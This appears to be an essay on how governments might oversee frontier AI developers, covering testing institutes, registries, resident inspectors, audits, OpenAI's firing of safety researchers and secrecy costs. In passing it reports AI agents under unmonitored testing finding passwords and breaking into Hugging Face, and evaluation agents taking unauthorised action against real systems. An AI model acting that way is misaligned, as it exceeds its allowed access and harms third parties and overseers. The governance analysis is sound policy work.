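Many governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, but these bodies can seldom compel anyone to cooperate. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. They read the original legal texts and separately coded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They also recorded who was responsible for enforcement and, when they could confirm that a jurisdiction had no rule in an area, counted that as a finding.

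Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the study had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction placed a binding duty on a developer to have its model evaluated. Almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on what it found, so an institute that discovers a dangerous model can usually do little more than report it to someone else. Four in five of the bodies responsible for AI had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so the duties they enforce mostly fall on the companies they already regulated, such as banks and online platforms.

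The study is a working paper, and because it counts provisions, it gives a minor reporting rule about the same weight as a major one. But it distinguishes countries that have a testing institute from those that can require developers to submit to tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute sees unreleased models only when a developer agrees. In 2024, for example, it tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The developer chooses which version to share, when, and for how long. If it declines, the institute can't order access or impose a fine. It can ask ministers to put pressure on the company or, if the model is released, test the public version like any other customer.

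The Commission was in much the same position until its powers over developers took effect in August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model for cybersecurity. IAPP reports that Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the hacking ability of its model Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission could only point out that it would soon have the power to insist on cooperation.

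Most countries could not easily copy this. Anton Leicht, a critic of such efforts whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, says countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders, because they have little hope of controlling how American companies build it. The EU can threaten to keep a model off a large market, but that threat is weaker when the developer doesn't intend to sell the model at all.

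### Registration and standing reports

New York's RAISE Act partly solves the jurisdiction problem. A large frontier developer must register with the state before it develops or uses a frontier model there, and must renew the registration every two years. The company therefore has to identify itself, and a failure to register is easy to prove. California has no such register. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

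A law could require developers to list every model above a certain level of computing power when training starts, and to update the entry when they give the model new tools or turn off its safeguards. The list would show which models developers run internally, which a register of developers does not. The July research model would have been on such a list long before it caused trouble.

Quarterly reports would be more useful if they included the evidence. Kwon and Casper suggest that developers could submit their underlying test data and methods, still in confidence, and that serious findings could automatically trigger a closer examination. The agency would need staff who can understand the data. It would also need time, because a developer can train a new model and retire an old one within three months.

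### Inspectors inside the building

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, where they can see monitoring data in real time instead of waiting for quarterly reports. Its rules give inspectors the same quick access as regular employees and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. US bank supervisors similarly keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks all year.

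An inspector at OpenAI might have seen the security incident of 5 July on the day it opened, five days before the agents found the passwords they used against Hugging Face. She might not have understood it any better than OpenAI's managers did, but she could have asked much earlier which tests were running without monitoring. OpenAI later concluded that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if the company had been using it on these tests.

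Banking also shows how inspectors can fail. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan's London office lost more than $6 billion, although the bank's main federal supervisor had dozens of examiners on site. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its regular reports, and that the supervisor had not noticed. Inspectors who spend years in one company may also adopt its point of view, so nuclear inspectors must move to another plant after a fixed number of years.

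Rotation would be harder in AI, which has only a few frontier developers and not many experts. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Also, only the country where a developer does its research could easily impose resident inspectors, so Britain would find it hard to place one in a San Francisco office.

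### Audits on the company's terms

Audits need fewer public employees than resident inspection. California's SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the OpenAI incident. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

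The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows how a company can limit the scope of a voluntary audit. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the researchers to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the first warning signs had appeared in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. They still published a detailed account of what the agents did, but the agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's managers should have acted sooner, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know. If the audit were compulsory, the law could set its scope.

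### The dismissals at OpenAI

The remaining route is an employee who speaks up. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face hack.

In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports very different accounts from the two sides. OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. Korbak says the company blamed how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on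 ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. A developer needs rules about who may share what, especially after a security breach, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. But whichever account is right, the dispute could discourage others from talking to outside investigators. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

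The law gives such employees limited protection. SB 53 covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who noticed strange network traffic might have no protection. The Act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, so it would probably not protect an employee who talked to METR. If an agency with legal powers had been investigating instead of METR, OpenAI would have had to answer its questions, and the researchers would not have had to judge how much the company wanted them to say.

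### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they disclose. A leaked evaluation could reveal to a rival how they train their models, and a freedom of information law might force an agency to publish documents received in confidence. An internal model may be worth more to a thief than any model on sale, and a government office that held copies of every developer's best unreleased model would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

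Official testers can also lose control of a model. Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute recorded 19 incidents, across ten of its own evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. These incidents are a strong argument against sending copies of dangerous models to several agencies with different levels of security.

Security concerns are a weaker argument against telling a regulator that unreleased models exist than against handing the models over. A regulator could begin by asking for a model's name, the computing power used to train it, the systems it can reach, the safeguards its developer has switched off and any recent incidents. Nobody could rebuild the model from this list, but a spy would find it useful, so the agency would have to protect it. Any testing could take place on the developer's own computers, as the EU's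 rules already allow. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators have long handled valuable secrets. Legislatures can exempt confidential reports from publication.

Kwon and Casper also doubt that developers protect internal models well enough without supervision. Precautions such as cutting a model off from the internet are expensive and slow research down, so companies racing their competitors have an incentive to skimp on them. OpenAI has since asked California to impose stronger cybersecurity requirements and make developers monitor new models during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, but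 he accepted that they might be necessary. Limiting the rules to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold would deal with much of the competition problem.

A broad rule could still burden harmless research, while an exemption for research would give companies a reason to call everything research. Kwon and Casper suggest looking instead at what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive systems, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The July test would have met the last condition from the start. Because the regulator would still depend on the company to disclose that a model met a condition, Kwon and Casper also consider requiring companies to report a model once the total computing power used to run it passes a threshold. That would be easier to check, but it would catch some harmless models that run all day and could miss a dangerous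 one that runs for an hour.
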